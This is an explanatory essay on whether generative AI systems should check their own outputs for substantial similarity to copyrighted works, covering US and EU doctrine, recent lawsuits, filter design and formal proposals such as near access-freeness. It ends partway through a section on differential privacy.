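# Should AI Systems Judge Whether Their Own Outputs Are Substantially Similar to Copyrighted Works?

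## What substantial similarity means and where a system could check for it

Substantial similarity is the test US courts use to decide whether one work takes so much from an earlier one that it infringes the earlier work's copyright. Judges developed it in disputes over finished works such as songs, plays, greeting cards and children's television shows. Generative AI systems produce text, pictures and music in enormous numbers, and almost none of these outputs will ever come before a judge. One proposal is that the systems should apply the test themselves and block any output they find substantially similar to a copyrighted work. Other proposals would leave the judgment to people and courts, or have the system measure the resemblance and warn the user without deciding whether it is substantial. Which approach is sensible depends a good deal on what the test involves and what a system would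 need to apply it.

### What a claimant must prove

A claimant in a US copyright suit must prove that she owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied protected aspects of her work. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, divided the copying requirement into two parts in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), a case about whether "Stairway to Heaven" borrowed from "Taurus", an earlier piece by the band Spirit.

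One part of proving infringement is showing that the defendant in fact copied the earlier work. Independent creation is a complete defence, so if two people separately write the same tune, neither infringes the other's copyright. Direct evidence of copying is rare, so claimants usually show that the defendant had access to the earlier work and that the two works share features coincidence would not explain. Any shared feature can count as evidence of copying, whether or not copyright protects it.

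The other part is unlawful appropriation. The claimant must show that the works are substantially similar in their protected expression, meaning the original way the author expressed something, as opposed to the underlying ideas, facts and conventions. Courts have often used "substantial similarity" loosely for both parts, and the Ninth Circuit admitted that its own decisions had added to the confusion. For decades it followed an "inverse ratio rule", under which strong proof of access reduced the amount of similarity a claimant had to show. It abolished the rule in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin*, partly because works are now so widely accessible. The change matters for AI because a developer that trained a model on much of the public internet had access to most of what is on it. Under the old rule, a claimant could have used that access to reduce the similarity required for any output. Access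 can now only help prove copying.

Fair use is a separate question, because a defendant can copy protected expression and still win if the law permits the particular use. In the dispute over a Kat Von D tattoo of Miles Davis, the tattooist conceded that some images of her work in progress reproduced the claimant's photograph, and the jury found those uses fair, according to JD Supra's *Facts Not Feelings*. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) lists three conditions for liability over a model's output: access, substantial similarity of protected expression, and no defence such as fair use. Even a flawless similarity checker would settle only one of these conditions. When that paper appeared in February 2026, no US court had ruled decisively on AI outputs, largely because plaintiffs had not produced enough evidence of infringing ones.

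### What filtration removes

Copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself. This principle is widely accepted, but no one can say exactly where the line falls. Judge Learned Hand gave the classic account in 1930. He argued that one can describe any play at increasing levels of generality, from the full dialogue up to a bare statement of what it is about, and that protection stops somewhere along that series, though he thought no one would ever be able to fix the point.

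In *Sid & Marty Krofft Television v. McDonald's* (1977), the Ninth Circuit showed why the line between idea and expression matters. If ownership, access and similarity were enough to prove infringement, the copyright holder of a cheap plaster nude could threaten every later maker of plaster nudes, since they all look much alike. Michelangelo's *David* is also, as an idea, a statue of a naked man, but Michelangelo added so much that it would deserve protection against even a poor imitation. The court also discussed an earlier case over a jewelled bee pin, in which copyright barred only identical copying because any two jewelled bees resemble each other. The amount of similarity that infringes therefore depends on the work, so a program could not use the same similarity score as the cutoff for both the bee and the *David*.

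Filtration is the step of setting the unprotected elements aside before anyone compares the works. The fullest version comes from *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), which Digital Law Online reproduces. An Altai employee had copied about 30 percent of one version of a program from a competitor's code. The competitor sued. Altai then rewrote the program so that none of the copied code remained, but the lawsuit went on over the structure that was left. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that sits in New York, recommended a method that lawyers now call abstraction-filtration-comparison:

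1. Break the earlier program down into levels of abstraction, from individual instructions up to its overall purpose.
2. At each level, strike out the ideas, the expression that an idea more or less forces on anyone who uses it (lawyers say the two have "merged"), the elements that outside constraints or convention dictate, and anything from the public domain.
3. Compare what is left, which the court called the "golden nugget", with the accused program, and consider how much the defendant took and how important that part is to the earlier work.

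Altai won on the rewritten version. The court illustrated conventional elements with a dispute over several works on the Hindenburg disaster, in which German beer halls and Nazi-era songs did not count toward similarity because any story set in that time and place would have them. Filtration also applies outside software. A Ninth Circuit ruling over *Top Gun*, summarised in JD Supra's *Top Gun and all that jazz*, confirms that general themes, overlapping facts and abstract resemblances are not enough to support a claim.

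### Who compares what is left

US courts disagree about who should compare the works. In *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), the songwriter Ira Arnstein accused Cole Porter of plagiarism. The Second Circuit let experts analyze the music to help determine whether Porter had copied it, but left ordinary listeners to decide whether any copying was improper, because popular songs earn their money from the listening public. This second step is called the ordinary-observer test. In his commentary on the case, Charles Cronin finds little in common between the songs beyond a few short motifs, such as four opening notes. He also notes that the dissenting judge thought the court had reversed the roles, and that experts are needed where the scope of protected expression is at issue.

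The Ninth Circuit set out its own two-step version of the test in *Krofft*. The owners of *H.R. Pufnstuf*, a children's show set in a fantasy land, sued McDonald's over its McDonaldland commercials. McDonald's lawyers listed the differences, down to Pufnstuf's cummerbund and Mayor McCheese's diplomatic sash. The court replied that no ordinary viewer, let alone a child, would notice such details, and that the commercials had captured the show's "total concept and feel". According to Bloomberg Government's *Tattoo Copyright Case Sparks Calls to Replace ‘Similarity’ Test*, that phrase comes from a 1970 case about greeting cards, most of whose elements were not protected individually.

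The two steps have changed since 1977. The extrinsic test originally compared ideas. Today the court first separates the protected elements from the unprotected ones, and the test then compares specific expressive elements analytically, with expert help. Under the intrinsic test, jurors rely on their own impression of the works, without experts. A claimant has to pass both tests. The Led Zeppelin jury found no extrinsic similarity, so it never reached the intrinsic test. The intrinsic test's survival is now in question. Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case* reported that counsel in that case have urged a larger Ninth Circuit panel to end it.

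### The European approach

EU law protects a work if it is the author's own intellectual creation, meaning it expresses free and creative choices that reflect the author's personality. Choices dictated by technical constraints do not qualify.

In December 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) applied this to furniture, in joined cases over dining tables sold by the Swedish group Mio and a shelving system sold by the German retailer konektra. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025), a court deciding infringement must ask whether the accused object reproduces the earlier work's creative elements "in a recognisable manner". Whether the two objects make the same overall visual impression is irrelevant, and so is the degree of the earlier work's originality. This test differs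 greatly from "total concept and feel". The national court must also identify the creative choices and may not presume them, according to IPPT's *CJEU about the originality, concept of work and copyright infringement* (2025). In practice, this requirement achieves much of what filtration does.

Under the EU test, copying even a minor part of a work may also infringe if that part expresses the author's own creation. Wolters Kluwer's *Author’s own personality reflected in works of applied art* accepts this but objects to the word "recognisable", because the Court never says who must do the recognising. Anyone building a checker for the EU would have to decide that themselves. Defences are a separate matter in Europe too. They include the pastiche exception, whose scope the Court clarified in April 2026, as Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies scope of exception for ‘pastiche’* reported.

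### A worked example: two mice

Suppose an artist draws a comic strip about Odile, a mouse who keeps a lighthouse. A user who has never heard of the strip asks an image generator for "a cheerful cartoon mouse by the sea" and gets a picture that looks a lot like Odile. The picture and the strip share these elements.

| Shared element | What filtration does with it |
|---|---|
| A mouse that walks upright and wears clothes | Removes it: an idea |
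| Round ears, whiskers, a long tail | Removes them: any drawing of a mouse needs them |
| Huge eyes and white gloves | Removes them: stock devices of cartooning |
| Lighthouse, oilskin coat, lantern | Removes them: standard for the theme |
| One arm raised, as in an engraving from the 1850s | Removes it: public domain |
| Heavy outlines and flat colour | Removes them: a technique open to anyone |
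| Left ear mended with three crossed red stitches | Leaves it in |
| A teapot for a hat, with a lit candle in the spout | Leaves it in |

In the strip, Odile also keeps a brass key knotted into her tail, which the generated mouse lacks. So three protected elements survive filtration, and the output has two of them, the stitches and the teapot. Readers probably remember her by the teapot. An expert would have a good case for extrinsic similarity, and jurors would then compare the two pictures as wholes and decide whether they seem too alike. Under the EU test, the stitches and the teapot are recognisable in the output, and changing the overall impression by moving the mouse from the lighthouse to a forest would not help the defendant.

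If the teapot and the stitches were removed from the generated picture and nothing else changed, the claim would almost certainly fail, because the two images would no longer have anything protected in common. But a program that gave the pair a similarity score, a number for how closely two works resemble each other, would probably lower it only slightly, since the ears, gloves, coat, lighthouse and outlines would all still match. A similarity score can therefore be high for reasons that are legally irrelevant.

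Filtration also applies to the earlier picture, because it is meant to establish what that artist owns. It requires information that neither picture contains. For example, nobody can tell from looking at Odile that her pose comes from an old engraving.

However, a combination of unprotected elements can be protected if their selection and arrangement are original enough. The court in *Sid & Marty Krofft Television v. McDonald's* relied on this principle when it refused to analyse the Pufnstuf characters element by element. The artist could argue that her combination of gloves, oilskin, lantern and raised arm is itself original. A checker that ruled out elements one at a time would not assess whether the combination was original.

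### Where a system could check, and what would do the checking

A system could check for similarity at any of three points, which differ mainly in the evidence available. When the request arrives, there is no output yet, so the only evidence is what the user typed or uploaded. Stopping a request takes little work, and it works best when the user asks for a protected character by name. A check at this point would miss Odile, whom the user never mentioned, and would block someone who wanted a lawful parody.

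A system can compare an output with a copyrighted work only once the output is finished. At that point, a program called an output filter can check the output and block it before the user sees it. The filter has to decide quickly, usually with no information about what the user intends, even though fair use depends largely on intention and context.

A later audit gives the developer time to sample stored outputs, consult lawyers and respond to complaints. But the user already has the picture by then, so an audit can only correct the system for future outputs or help to settle a claim.

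The simplest candidate for doing the check is the generating model itself, which already has the request and its own draft and needs no extra machinery. However, it has no library of works to compare the draft against. Training leaves it with numerical weights, which sometimes let it closely reproduce parts of its training data (memorization) but don't let it look up the original of something it has just written.

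A monitor model is a separate AI model that reads requests or outputs and decides whether they break a policy. In principle, it can reason in words about stock elements and merged ideas. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar research system for EU law, in which ten evaluators, all running on OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano model, score the similarity of texts on different legal and literary criteria. A monitor also has no library of works to compare against unless someone gives it one.

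A matching program has the opposite strengths. It compares the output with a database of reference works, the earlier works that an output might infringe, and returns a score for each. It can search a very large collection quickly and reliably find close copies of works in it. On its own, it does not filter out unprotected elements, and it cannot match a work that is not in the database. A developer could use a matching program to find candidates and a monitor model to examine them.

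None of the three has a definition to work from, so any checker relies on someone's guess about what counts as substantially similar. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025), a mathematical treatment of copyright protection for generative models, assumes a function that determines whether two works are substantially similar, and leaves its content to the law because a precise definition may be impossible.

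### Finding the reference work

In a copyright lawsuit, the claimant gives the court the two works to compare. Legal tests assume this, and so do many technical proposals. *AMCR* (2025), a framework for judging images, compares a generated image $I_g$ with a reference image $I_r$ chosen by the copyright holder and declares infringement if their similarity score $D(I_g, I_r)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The formula has no term for independent creation or fair use. It also assumes the copyright holder has already found the two images to compare. This suits the framework's intended use, which is complaints about images already in circulation.

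A generator checking its own output has no claimant to identify the work, so it must find Odile before anyone can filter her picture and compare what is left. No complete catalogue exists to search, because copyright arises when an author fixes an original work in a tangible form. If liability requires copying, and a model's access comes mostly through its training data, the developer can in principle limit the search to that data plus whatever the user uploaded or the system fetched from the web. Even so, the model may have learned Odile from fan drawings and T-shirts, without the original strip being in the training data.

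Searching many works also increases the number of mistakes. If a program wrongly judged two unrelated works too similar once in every million comparisons, that error rate would be excellent for a court comparing one pair. But if the program checked each output against ten million works, it would produce an average of ten false matches per output.

The best-known version of a work may also be the wrong reference. The copyright at issue in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* covered only the single page of sheet music that Spirit's publisher had deposited in 1967, under the statute then in force. The court therefore excluded the album recording, which had embellishments that the sheet music lacked, from the comparison. A database built from recordings would have compared the new song with the album version instead of the sheet music.

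The search is harder for some common kinds of output than for others. A near copy, such as Odile's own picture with the colours shifted, has one reference work, and a matching program with the right database should find it. A sequel or a summary may share no sentence or image with its source, though it can still take protected characters or plot. A blend combines recognizable elements of several earlier works, such as Odile's teapot and another artist's dragon, so its similarity score against either source may be low.

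The last kind is style imitation, such as a new picture in the strip artist's manner that reproduces none of her pictures. There is no particular reference work to find in this case. The economists Liang and Lu (2026), in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, think substantial similarity is the wrong test for systems that can do this. They would call an output infringing if the system could not have generated it without a given work in its training data, a test that doesn't rely on comparing the two works.

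## The case for checking outputs before release

Supporters of automatic checking, who include film studios, music publishers, some regulators and the researchers who build checkers, argue that a developer can find many of the works its model might copy more easily than anyone else can, and should block outputs that come too close to them. This argument does not require the developer to find every such work.

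### Volume, knowledge and cost

If an image service produced ten million pictures a day and a human reviewer spent one minute on each, the service would need about 21,000 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. A minute is also far too short to filter out the unprotected elements of a picture, let alone search for the works it might resemble. The U.S. Copyright Office's May 2025 report on AI training, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, warns that the speed and scale of generation could also dilute the markets for human work. But it observes that most outputs contain no protected expression from the training data, so people would not have to review all ten million pictures. At this volume, only a program can pick out the few that need review.

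Users are badly placed to check outputs themselves. The user who asked for a cheerful cartoon mouse had never heard of Odile. If that user prints the picture on tote bags, the strip's artist can sue, and under US law an honest mistake may reduce the damages but does not excuse the infringement. The developer is better placed to check because it chose the training data and often still has it.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic over the books it used to train its Claude models. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated books, most of which came with a catalogue listing details such as title, author and ISBN. It later bought and scanned millions of print books, catalogued those too, and worked on tools for searching the collection. A company with such a collection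 already has most of what a program needs to check outputs for matches with books.

Image developers often have poorer records. Cooper, Martens and colleagues report in *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* (2025) that fewer than one in a thousand entries in LAION-5B, the largest public image dataset, carry any licence information. A developer could therefore find that an output closely matches a training image without knowing who, if anyone, owns that image.

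The argument from cost resembles a rule for negligence that Learned Hand proposed in 1947, in a case about a runaway barge. Hand thought a precaution was worth taking if it cost less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. For an output filter, checking pays when

$$c + wb < prL$$

Here $c$ is the cost of checking one output, $w$ is the share of outputs that the filter wrongly blocks, and $b$ is the cost of each wrongful block. On the other side, $p$ is the probability that an output infringes, $r$ is the share of infringing outputs that the filter catches, and $L$ is the average loss from each infringing output that is released.

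Checking outputs before release is cheaper than facing lawsuits only if the filter is fairly accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that one output in 100,000 infringes, each infringing output released costs $500, and the filter catches 80 percent of them. The filter then saves 0.4 cents per output. If each check costs 0.1 cents and each wrongly blocked output costs 10 cents, a filter that wrongly blocks 1 percent of outputs costs 0.2 cents per output, so checking saves money. A filter that wrongly blocks 5 percent costs 0.6 cents per output, which is more than it saves.

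The developer's calculation will also differ from society's, because most artists never discover that a model has copied them, so they, not the developer, bear most of $L$. This is one reason rightsholders want the law to push developers to check outputs.

### The studios' case against Midjourney

Film studios are trying to get a court to make the image generator Midjourney block outputs that copy their characters. Disney and Universal sued in June 2025, and Warner Bros. filed its own suit a few months later. Disney and Universal pointed out that Midjourney already blocked violent images and nudity, and alleged that it could block their characters in the same way. They said that other AI companies had adopted such measures and that Midjourney had ignored their requests to do so. *Midjourney* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the characters include Bart Simpson and Darth Vader, and that the studios'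 lead lawyer says they want to stop the copying without shutting the company down.

The comparison with nudity is imperfect because a program needs a reference work to judge similarity but not to detect nudity. This matters less for Darth Vader than for Odile, because a studio can supply a list of its famous characters and many pictures of each.

Midjourney argues that training on the characters is fair use. *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) reported that the company was also demanding the studios' records of their own use of AI.

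On September 29, 2026, with the case still some way from a decision, a magistrate judge approved an agreement on training data, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026). Midjourney must give the studios' lawyers a complete copy of the training data for its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model, including captions, metadata and any embedding vectors it has kept. These vectors are lists of numbers that represent images, and a matching program can compare them to find near copies. The order was meant to provide evidence for the lawsuit, but it also shows that an image developer may already store much of the material needed for a checker.

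The legal basis for penalising companies that lack a filter is less secure. In July 2026 Midjourney asked the court to reject the studios' claim of contributory infringement, which would make the company responsible for its users' copying. It cited a March 2026 Supreme Court decision that limited this kind of liability for internet providers. According to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, the studios replied that the decision still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement. The judge had not ruled by mid-October. If Midjourney wins on this point, a company may not be liable for what its users do merely because it failed to install a filter, and the studios would have to rely on their claim that Midjourney itself infringes.

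### Who answers for an output

In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a suit over song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced. GEMA, the society that manages rights for German songwriters, had brought the suit. The court held OpenAI responsible for those outputs rather than the users, who had typed only simple prompts. An operator that is responsible for its model's outputs has a reason to check them before release.

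However, the court also treated the model itself as a copy of the lyrics. An output filter does not remove that copy from the weights, so under this reading OpenAI could block every lyric and still infringe.

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* disputes that reading. It argues that a file is a copy only if people can retrieve the work from it, so an encrypted PDF that nobody has the key to is arguably not a copy, even though it contains all the information. If that is right, a filter that reliably stops the model from outputting the lyrics should help the operator's case. The paper also gives more weight than the Munich court did to the user's role, including how specific the prompt was and how much of the work the user supplied. It still favours checking, and recommends that developers assess outputs for infringement risk instead of measuring memorization in general.

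The Code of Practice for the EU's AI Act also asks developers to limit both memorization of copyrighted training content and infringing outputs, according to Cooper and colleagues. It lets developers choose how, and careful training may work as well as a filter.

### What US law has rewarded

In the United States, the strongest legal incentive to check outputs comes from fair use, the defence developers rely on when authors sue them over training. Courts weigh four factors, including how much of the work the defendant used and how the use affects the work's market. In June 2025, two judges in the same California district considered what users could obtain from the developer's model, and in both cases their findings helped the developer.

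In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models had memorized the authors' books almost word for word. That did not defeat fair use, because users reached the models only through software that filtered requests and answers, and the authors did not allege that any infringing text had got through. Alsup wrote that the software was there to "ensure that no infringing output ever reached the users". He found the copying for training especially reasonable for that reason, and said the authors would have a different case if the outputs had infringed.

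He compared the filter to the limits in Google Books, which a federal appeals court had found to be fair use in 2015. Google scanned entire books but showed at most three snippets per search, each about an eighth of a page. It permanently withheld one page in ten and turned snippets off for dictionaries and cookbooks, where a snippet might be all the reader needs.

The other case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, concerned Meta's Llama models. After the models' initial training, Meta trained them further not to reproduce certain text, a step it called "mitigations". The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) describes how the two sides tested the models. Meta's expert used prompts designed to make a model recite its training data, and could not get more than 50 tokens (words and punctuation marks) from any of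 the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs' expert got 50 tokens in 60 percent of tests with the Llama model most prone to reciting, but conceded that the model could not reproduce any significant percentage of a book. Judge Vince Chhabria noted that Google Books had been fair use even though users could piece together snippets amounting to 16 percent of a book, and concluded that Llama's recitations did no meaningful harm to the market.

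The Copyright Office took a similar position a month earlier. It thought the amount a developer copied should count less against fair use if the developer had effective limits on what its model could output. It listed several kinds of safeguard:

- filters that block requests likely to produce copyrighted content;
- training that makes infringing outputs less likely;
- standing instructions to the model, for example not to imitate living artists;
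- output filters.

The report's authority is uncertain. The Office released it as a "pre-publication" version, and HHR Art Law (2025) noted that the Office had not issued a final version after the Trump administration fired the Librarian of Congress.

Whitford (2026) reports in *US judges stay true to ‘substantial similarity’ test in weighing AI output* that US judges have continued to require substantial similarity when copyright owners sue over outputs, and adds that infringing outputs may weaken the argument that training is fair use. A developer therefore risks much more than the damages for one picture, since a few close copies could help defeat its fair use defence of the whole training run.

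### Whether a credited filter applies the legal test

No court credited these safeguards for judging substantial similarity. Google counted snippets, and the experts in *Kadrey* counted tokens. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* never challenged Anthropic's filter, so Alsup did not need to examine how it decided what to block. The law firm Wiggin points out that he also did not decide whether the output was lawful before filtering. He left open whether any copying of books to build the filter was lawful. On that last point, supporters of checking can reasonably reply that US courts have found it fair use to copy whole works for plagiarism-detection software.

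Counting matching tokens is a poor test of whether a text copies a novel, since a retelling can take the plot and characters without matching 50 tokens in a row. Chhabria accepted that text similar enough to infringe would threaten the market for a book, but the experts' figures measured only recitation. Flynn and Tagavi criticise both rulings in *Missed Anthropic Perspectives & Mixed AI Meta-Phors Cloud Copyright Law* for leaving the law on non-literal copying largely unexplored. Some researchers are trying to address non-literal copying with checkers, such as CopyJudge, that imitate the steps courts use to judge similarity.

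Developers may also build filters mainly to impress judges. A missed copy can become evidence against the developer, while a user whose lawful parody is blocked will probably just try another prompt, so the developer has a reason to block too much. The instruction not to imitate living artists may already be an example. It is easy to write and looks responsible, but it has little to do with substantial similarity because copyright does not protect style as such.

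Supporters can answer that a filter decides only whether to release one draft, not whether the draft infringes copyright. A user who loses a draft can ask for another, but an artist cannot recall a picture that has spread online. This argument is persuasive for near copies, where few lawful uses are at stake and the filter will usually be right. It is less persuasive for parody and commentary, which deliberately resemble the original, so the filter will probably block the next draft too.

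They can also point out that the law favors guardrails that work. The Copyright Office gave credit only where guardrails prevent infringing outputs, and acknowledged that the parties in current lawsuits disagree about how well they work. Opponents can test a filter, as the plaintiffs' expert tested Llama, and rightsholders can negotiate a say in how it performs. In a deal with music publishers reported in January 2025, Anthropic agreed to apply its existing guardrails to new models and to give the publishers a way to intervene if the guardrails failed. Four months earlier, the publishers had told the court that those guardrails were inconsistent and easy to evade.

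Even a filter that applied the substantial similarity test perfectly would not prevent all the harm that rightsholders complain about. Chhabria thought the most promising argument against training was that models can flood the market with romance novels or gardening books that compete with the originals without being similar enough to infringe. Meta won largely because the plaintiffs offered no evidence of this.

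## The case for leaving the judgment to people and courts

Even a filter that decides only whether to release one draft needs a rule for how similar is too similar. Many legal scholars and computer scientists doubt that anyone can write that rule, and would rather leave the decision to people who can hear evidence. Some computer scientists have tried to write a mathematical version, and their results mostly support those doubts.

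### No definition to program

A developer can prove that its outputs never infringe only if infringement has a formal definition. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) points out that no formal definition of substantial similarity is widely accepted. A developer that trains on copyrighted works can therefore make infringing outputs rarer but cannot promise that there will be none. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann treat similarity as a question for a jury because it depends on how audiences respond to the works, and they think nobody can predict how juries would react to every variation a model might produce.

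One example is the prompt "ice princess" in the image generator Midjourney. It produces women in blue and white with flowing hair and ice crystals, who look a lot like Elsa from Disney's *Frozen*. Most of the shared features are standard for wintry glamour, so anyone may use them, but some may have become standard only because of *Frozen*. A program would have to know which features were conventions at the time of the comparison, and conventions change.

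The legal test may change too. In *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down*, Lemley (2024) argues that courts may have to abandon the substantial similarity test, or apply it very differently, for works that people make with AI. In his view, the human creativity in such works lies in the prompt, and two similar outputs are poor evidence that one user copied another's prompt. Lemley discloses that he represents Stability AI, which makes an image generator, in copyright lawsuits. If a court adopted a new test, existing filters would keep applying the old one until their developers changed them.

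Without a formal definition of substantial similarity, no check can guarantee compliance, but a check can still be useful. Email providers filter spam without a formal definition of spam, and record labels clear songs for release without a formal definition of copying. People cannot guarantee compliance either, and they often disagree about similarity. The argument is therefore a strong objection to a developer's claim that its filter makes outputs legally safe, but not to a claim that the filter catches most near copies.

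### What an output does not show

Suppose an image generator draws Odile, a comic-strip mouse, for four users. One is the strip's artist, who is sketching next week's episode. Another works for a publisher that has bought a licence. The third is writing a parody, and the fourth sells tote bags. The four pictures could be identical, yet only the tote-bag seller is clearly infringing. A filter that checks only the picture has to treat all four users the same, so it will either block at least two lawful uses or allow the infringing one. Judging similarity more accurately would not help, because the similarity is the same in all four cases.

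Copyright disputes can depend on facts that do not appear in the works. The photographer Lynn Goldsmith allowed Andy Warhol to use her portrait of the singer Prince as a reference for a single illustration, and Warhol made 16 works from it (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023, *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*). Nobody could tell from the works alone which of them the licence covered.

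An output also doesn't show whether anyone copied. Lee and colleagues list several innocent reasons why two works might match. Both may draw on the same older work, both may accurately depict Grand Central Station at midday, the match may be a coincidence, or the claimant may have copied the defendant. A human defendant can bring evidence of how the work came about. When a songwriter accused the Bee Gees of copying "How Deep Is Your Love", they produced a tape of themselves composing it. The nearest equivalent for a model is its training data, but the claimant needs to find only one similar work there, while the developer would have to show that nothing in the data came from the claimant's work.

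Supporters of filters can reply that a developer could collect some of these facts by verifying the artist's account or asking the publisher for a licence number. That would solve the problem for those two users but not for the parodist, because a court deciding fair use has to weigh the parody's purpose and its effect on the market for the strip, and there is no record of either for the developer to check.

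### Private rules without an appeal

The rap group 2 Live Crew copied a good deal of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" for a parody, and in 1994 the US Supreme Court held that a commercial parody could be fair use. If the group had written its song with a model that blocked close matches to existing lyrics, it would never have seen the draft, and the case would not have reached the Court. Elkin-Koren and colleagues worry that this could happen on a large scale. They argue that copyright law encourages authors to borrow ideas and facts, and sometimes protected expression too, so a filter that removes lawful borrowing works against the law's purpose.

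*Not All Similarities Are Created Equal* (Hacohen, Haviv et al., 2024) cites several scholars who think vague copyright doctrine already leads to overprotection and discourages speech. A developer that wants to avoid lawsuits will add its own margin of caution.

Courts also make mistakes, but they leave a public record that later litigants can attack, and the Ninth Circuit eventually abolished its inverse ratio rule. When an AI filter blocks a draft, there is no written opinion and no opposing party. The user sees a refusal, often without a reason, and tries something else. If many artists work this way, the filter's threshold will in practice limit what they make, although no legislature or judge chose it.

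A user can still draw the parody by hand or try another generator, so one company's filter limits what its product will make without changing what the law allows. That argument is weaker if a few companies supply most generators and rightsholders negotiate similar filters with all of them. Developers could also offer appeals. Suppose a service that made ten million pictures a day blocked 1 percent of them, and users appealed one block in twenty. At ten minutes per appeal, about 100 full-time reviewers could handle them all. Ten minutes is too short for a proper fair use analysis, but developers choose whether to offer any appeal at all.

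### Near access-freeness

In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023), Vyas, Kakade and Barak avoid defining similarity by measuring how much a model's behaviour differs from that of a model that never had access to the copyrighted work. They reason that a person who has never seen a work cannot copy it, so any resemblance is coincidental.

For each copyrighted work $C$ in the training data, let $\text{safe}_C$ be a model whose training data did not include $C$. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the real model produces output $y$ in response to prompt $x$. The real model is $k$-near access-free if, for every prompt and every work $C$,

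$$\max_y \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\text{safe}_C(y \mid x)} \le k$$

The authors also consider less strict ways of measuring the difference. If $V_C$ is the event that the output is substantially similar to $C$, whatever the law takes that to mean, it follows that

$$p(V_C \mid x) \le 2^{k} \cdot \text{safe}_C(V_C \mid x)$$

Each extra bit in $k$ doubles the risk the bound allows. Suppose a model that had never seen Odile would draw something too close to her once in a million tries. A model with $k = 1$ would then do so at most twice in a million tries, and a model with $k = 10$ at most about once in a thousand. At $k = 20$ the bound exceeds 100 percent, so it no longer limits the risk.

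A developer can build such a model by splitting the training data in two, training a model on each half, giving each output the lower of the two models' probabilities, and rescaling the results to add up to 100 percent. In this example, adapted from one by Vyas and colleagues, Model 1 has memorized Odile and Model 2 has memorized another artist's pirate cat.

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Smaller of the two | After rescaling |
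|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odile | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pirate cat | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary mice | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Each model copies half the time. The combined model never copies and is twice as likely as either one to draw an ordinary mouse, so $k = 1$.

However, the same recipe can reproduce a work word for word. In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, the computer scientist Aloni Cohen imagines a training method that stores a table linking the ideas in each work to the work itself. A user who asks for rhyming advice about facing life's fears might then get the whole of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* Suppose Model 1 always returns the book for that prompt, and Model 2, which never saw it, would write it by accident once in a trillion tries. The smaller of the two probabilities is one in a trillion for the book and zero for everything else, so after rescaling, the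 book is certain to appear. For that prompt $k$ is about 40, which is high enough to show the problem, but the recipe doesn't limit $k$, so the user still gets the book.

Even a small, fixed $k$ does not solve this, because each answer can leak a little information and a user can piece the training data together from many answers. Cohen's examples depend on training methods designed to leak, so they show only that near access-freeness does not guarantee what its name suggests. He accepts that it may still protect people in many ordinary situations.

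Lee and colleagues object to the legal premise, because in copyright law a defendant who copied from the claimant cannot escape liability by showing that he would otherwise have copied the same thing from somewhere else. If the training data contains many images of Odile T-shirts, models trained with and without the strip will both draw Odile. They will behave alike, so $k$ will be small even though the picture infringes.

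### Comparing the lengths of descriptions

Scheffler, Tromer and Varia (2022), in *Formalizing Human Ingenuity*, do compare the two works, and they designed their test for a lawsuit. The two sides first agree on what is unprotected in each work and on any relevant public material, and both may use all of this for free. The claimant then writes the shortest program she can that produces the accused work with the original to hand. The defendant writes the shortest program he can that produces it without the original's protected parts. The cost of a program is its length plus the logarithm of its running time, so a short program gains little by searching through every possible picture until it hits the right one. The score is the difference:

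$$\text{score} = \text{cost without the original} - \text{cost with the original}$$

Suppose it takes 5,000 bits to describe the generated mouse using only the free material, and 700 of these describe the teapot hat and the red stitches. If the strip is also available, a 100-bit instruction can copy both features, so the description shrinks to 4,400 bits and the score is the difference, 600. If the generated mouse had no teapot or stitches, the strip would not shorten the description and the score would be zero. The test by Scheffler and colleagues therefore responds to the legally relevant features far more than an ordinary similarity score would.

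The paper checks its test against well-known rulings. In one, a phone book publisher had copied 1,309 listings from a rival's directory into its own book of 46,878. The Supreme Court found no infringement, because the rival's facts and alphabetical order were not original. The test gives those facts to both sides of its comparison, so access to the rival's book saves almost nothing. The test also agrees with the rulings on the jewelled bee pin and Altai's rewritten program. But the precedents that the paper works through in detail all ended without infringement, so they do not show that the score rises when a work does infringe.

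Nobody can calculate the shortest possible program in general, so in practice the test relies on two opponents who each try to find a short one. It produces a number but sets no cutoff, and a court has to filter out unprotected material before the comparison can start. Elkin-Koren and colleagues say the approach overlooks the difference between ideas and expression. That is a little unfair, since the test has a place for unprotected material, but the court still has the hard work of identifying it. An output filter has no opposing parties and nobody to settle what is unprotected. The paper that proposes the test says it does not aim to automate the legal system, and the test would be more useful to a judge than to a filter.

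### Whether copyright reduces to privacy

Near access-freeness resembles differential privacy, an older idea from research on protecting personal data. A training method is differentially private if adding any one item to the training data, or removing it, changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a tiny allowance $\delta$. A small $\varepsilon$ means no single item has much influence. Several researchers have suggested that training this way would also prevent copying.

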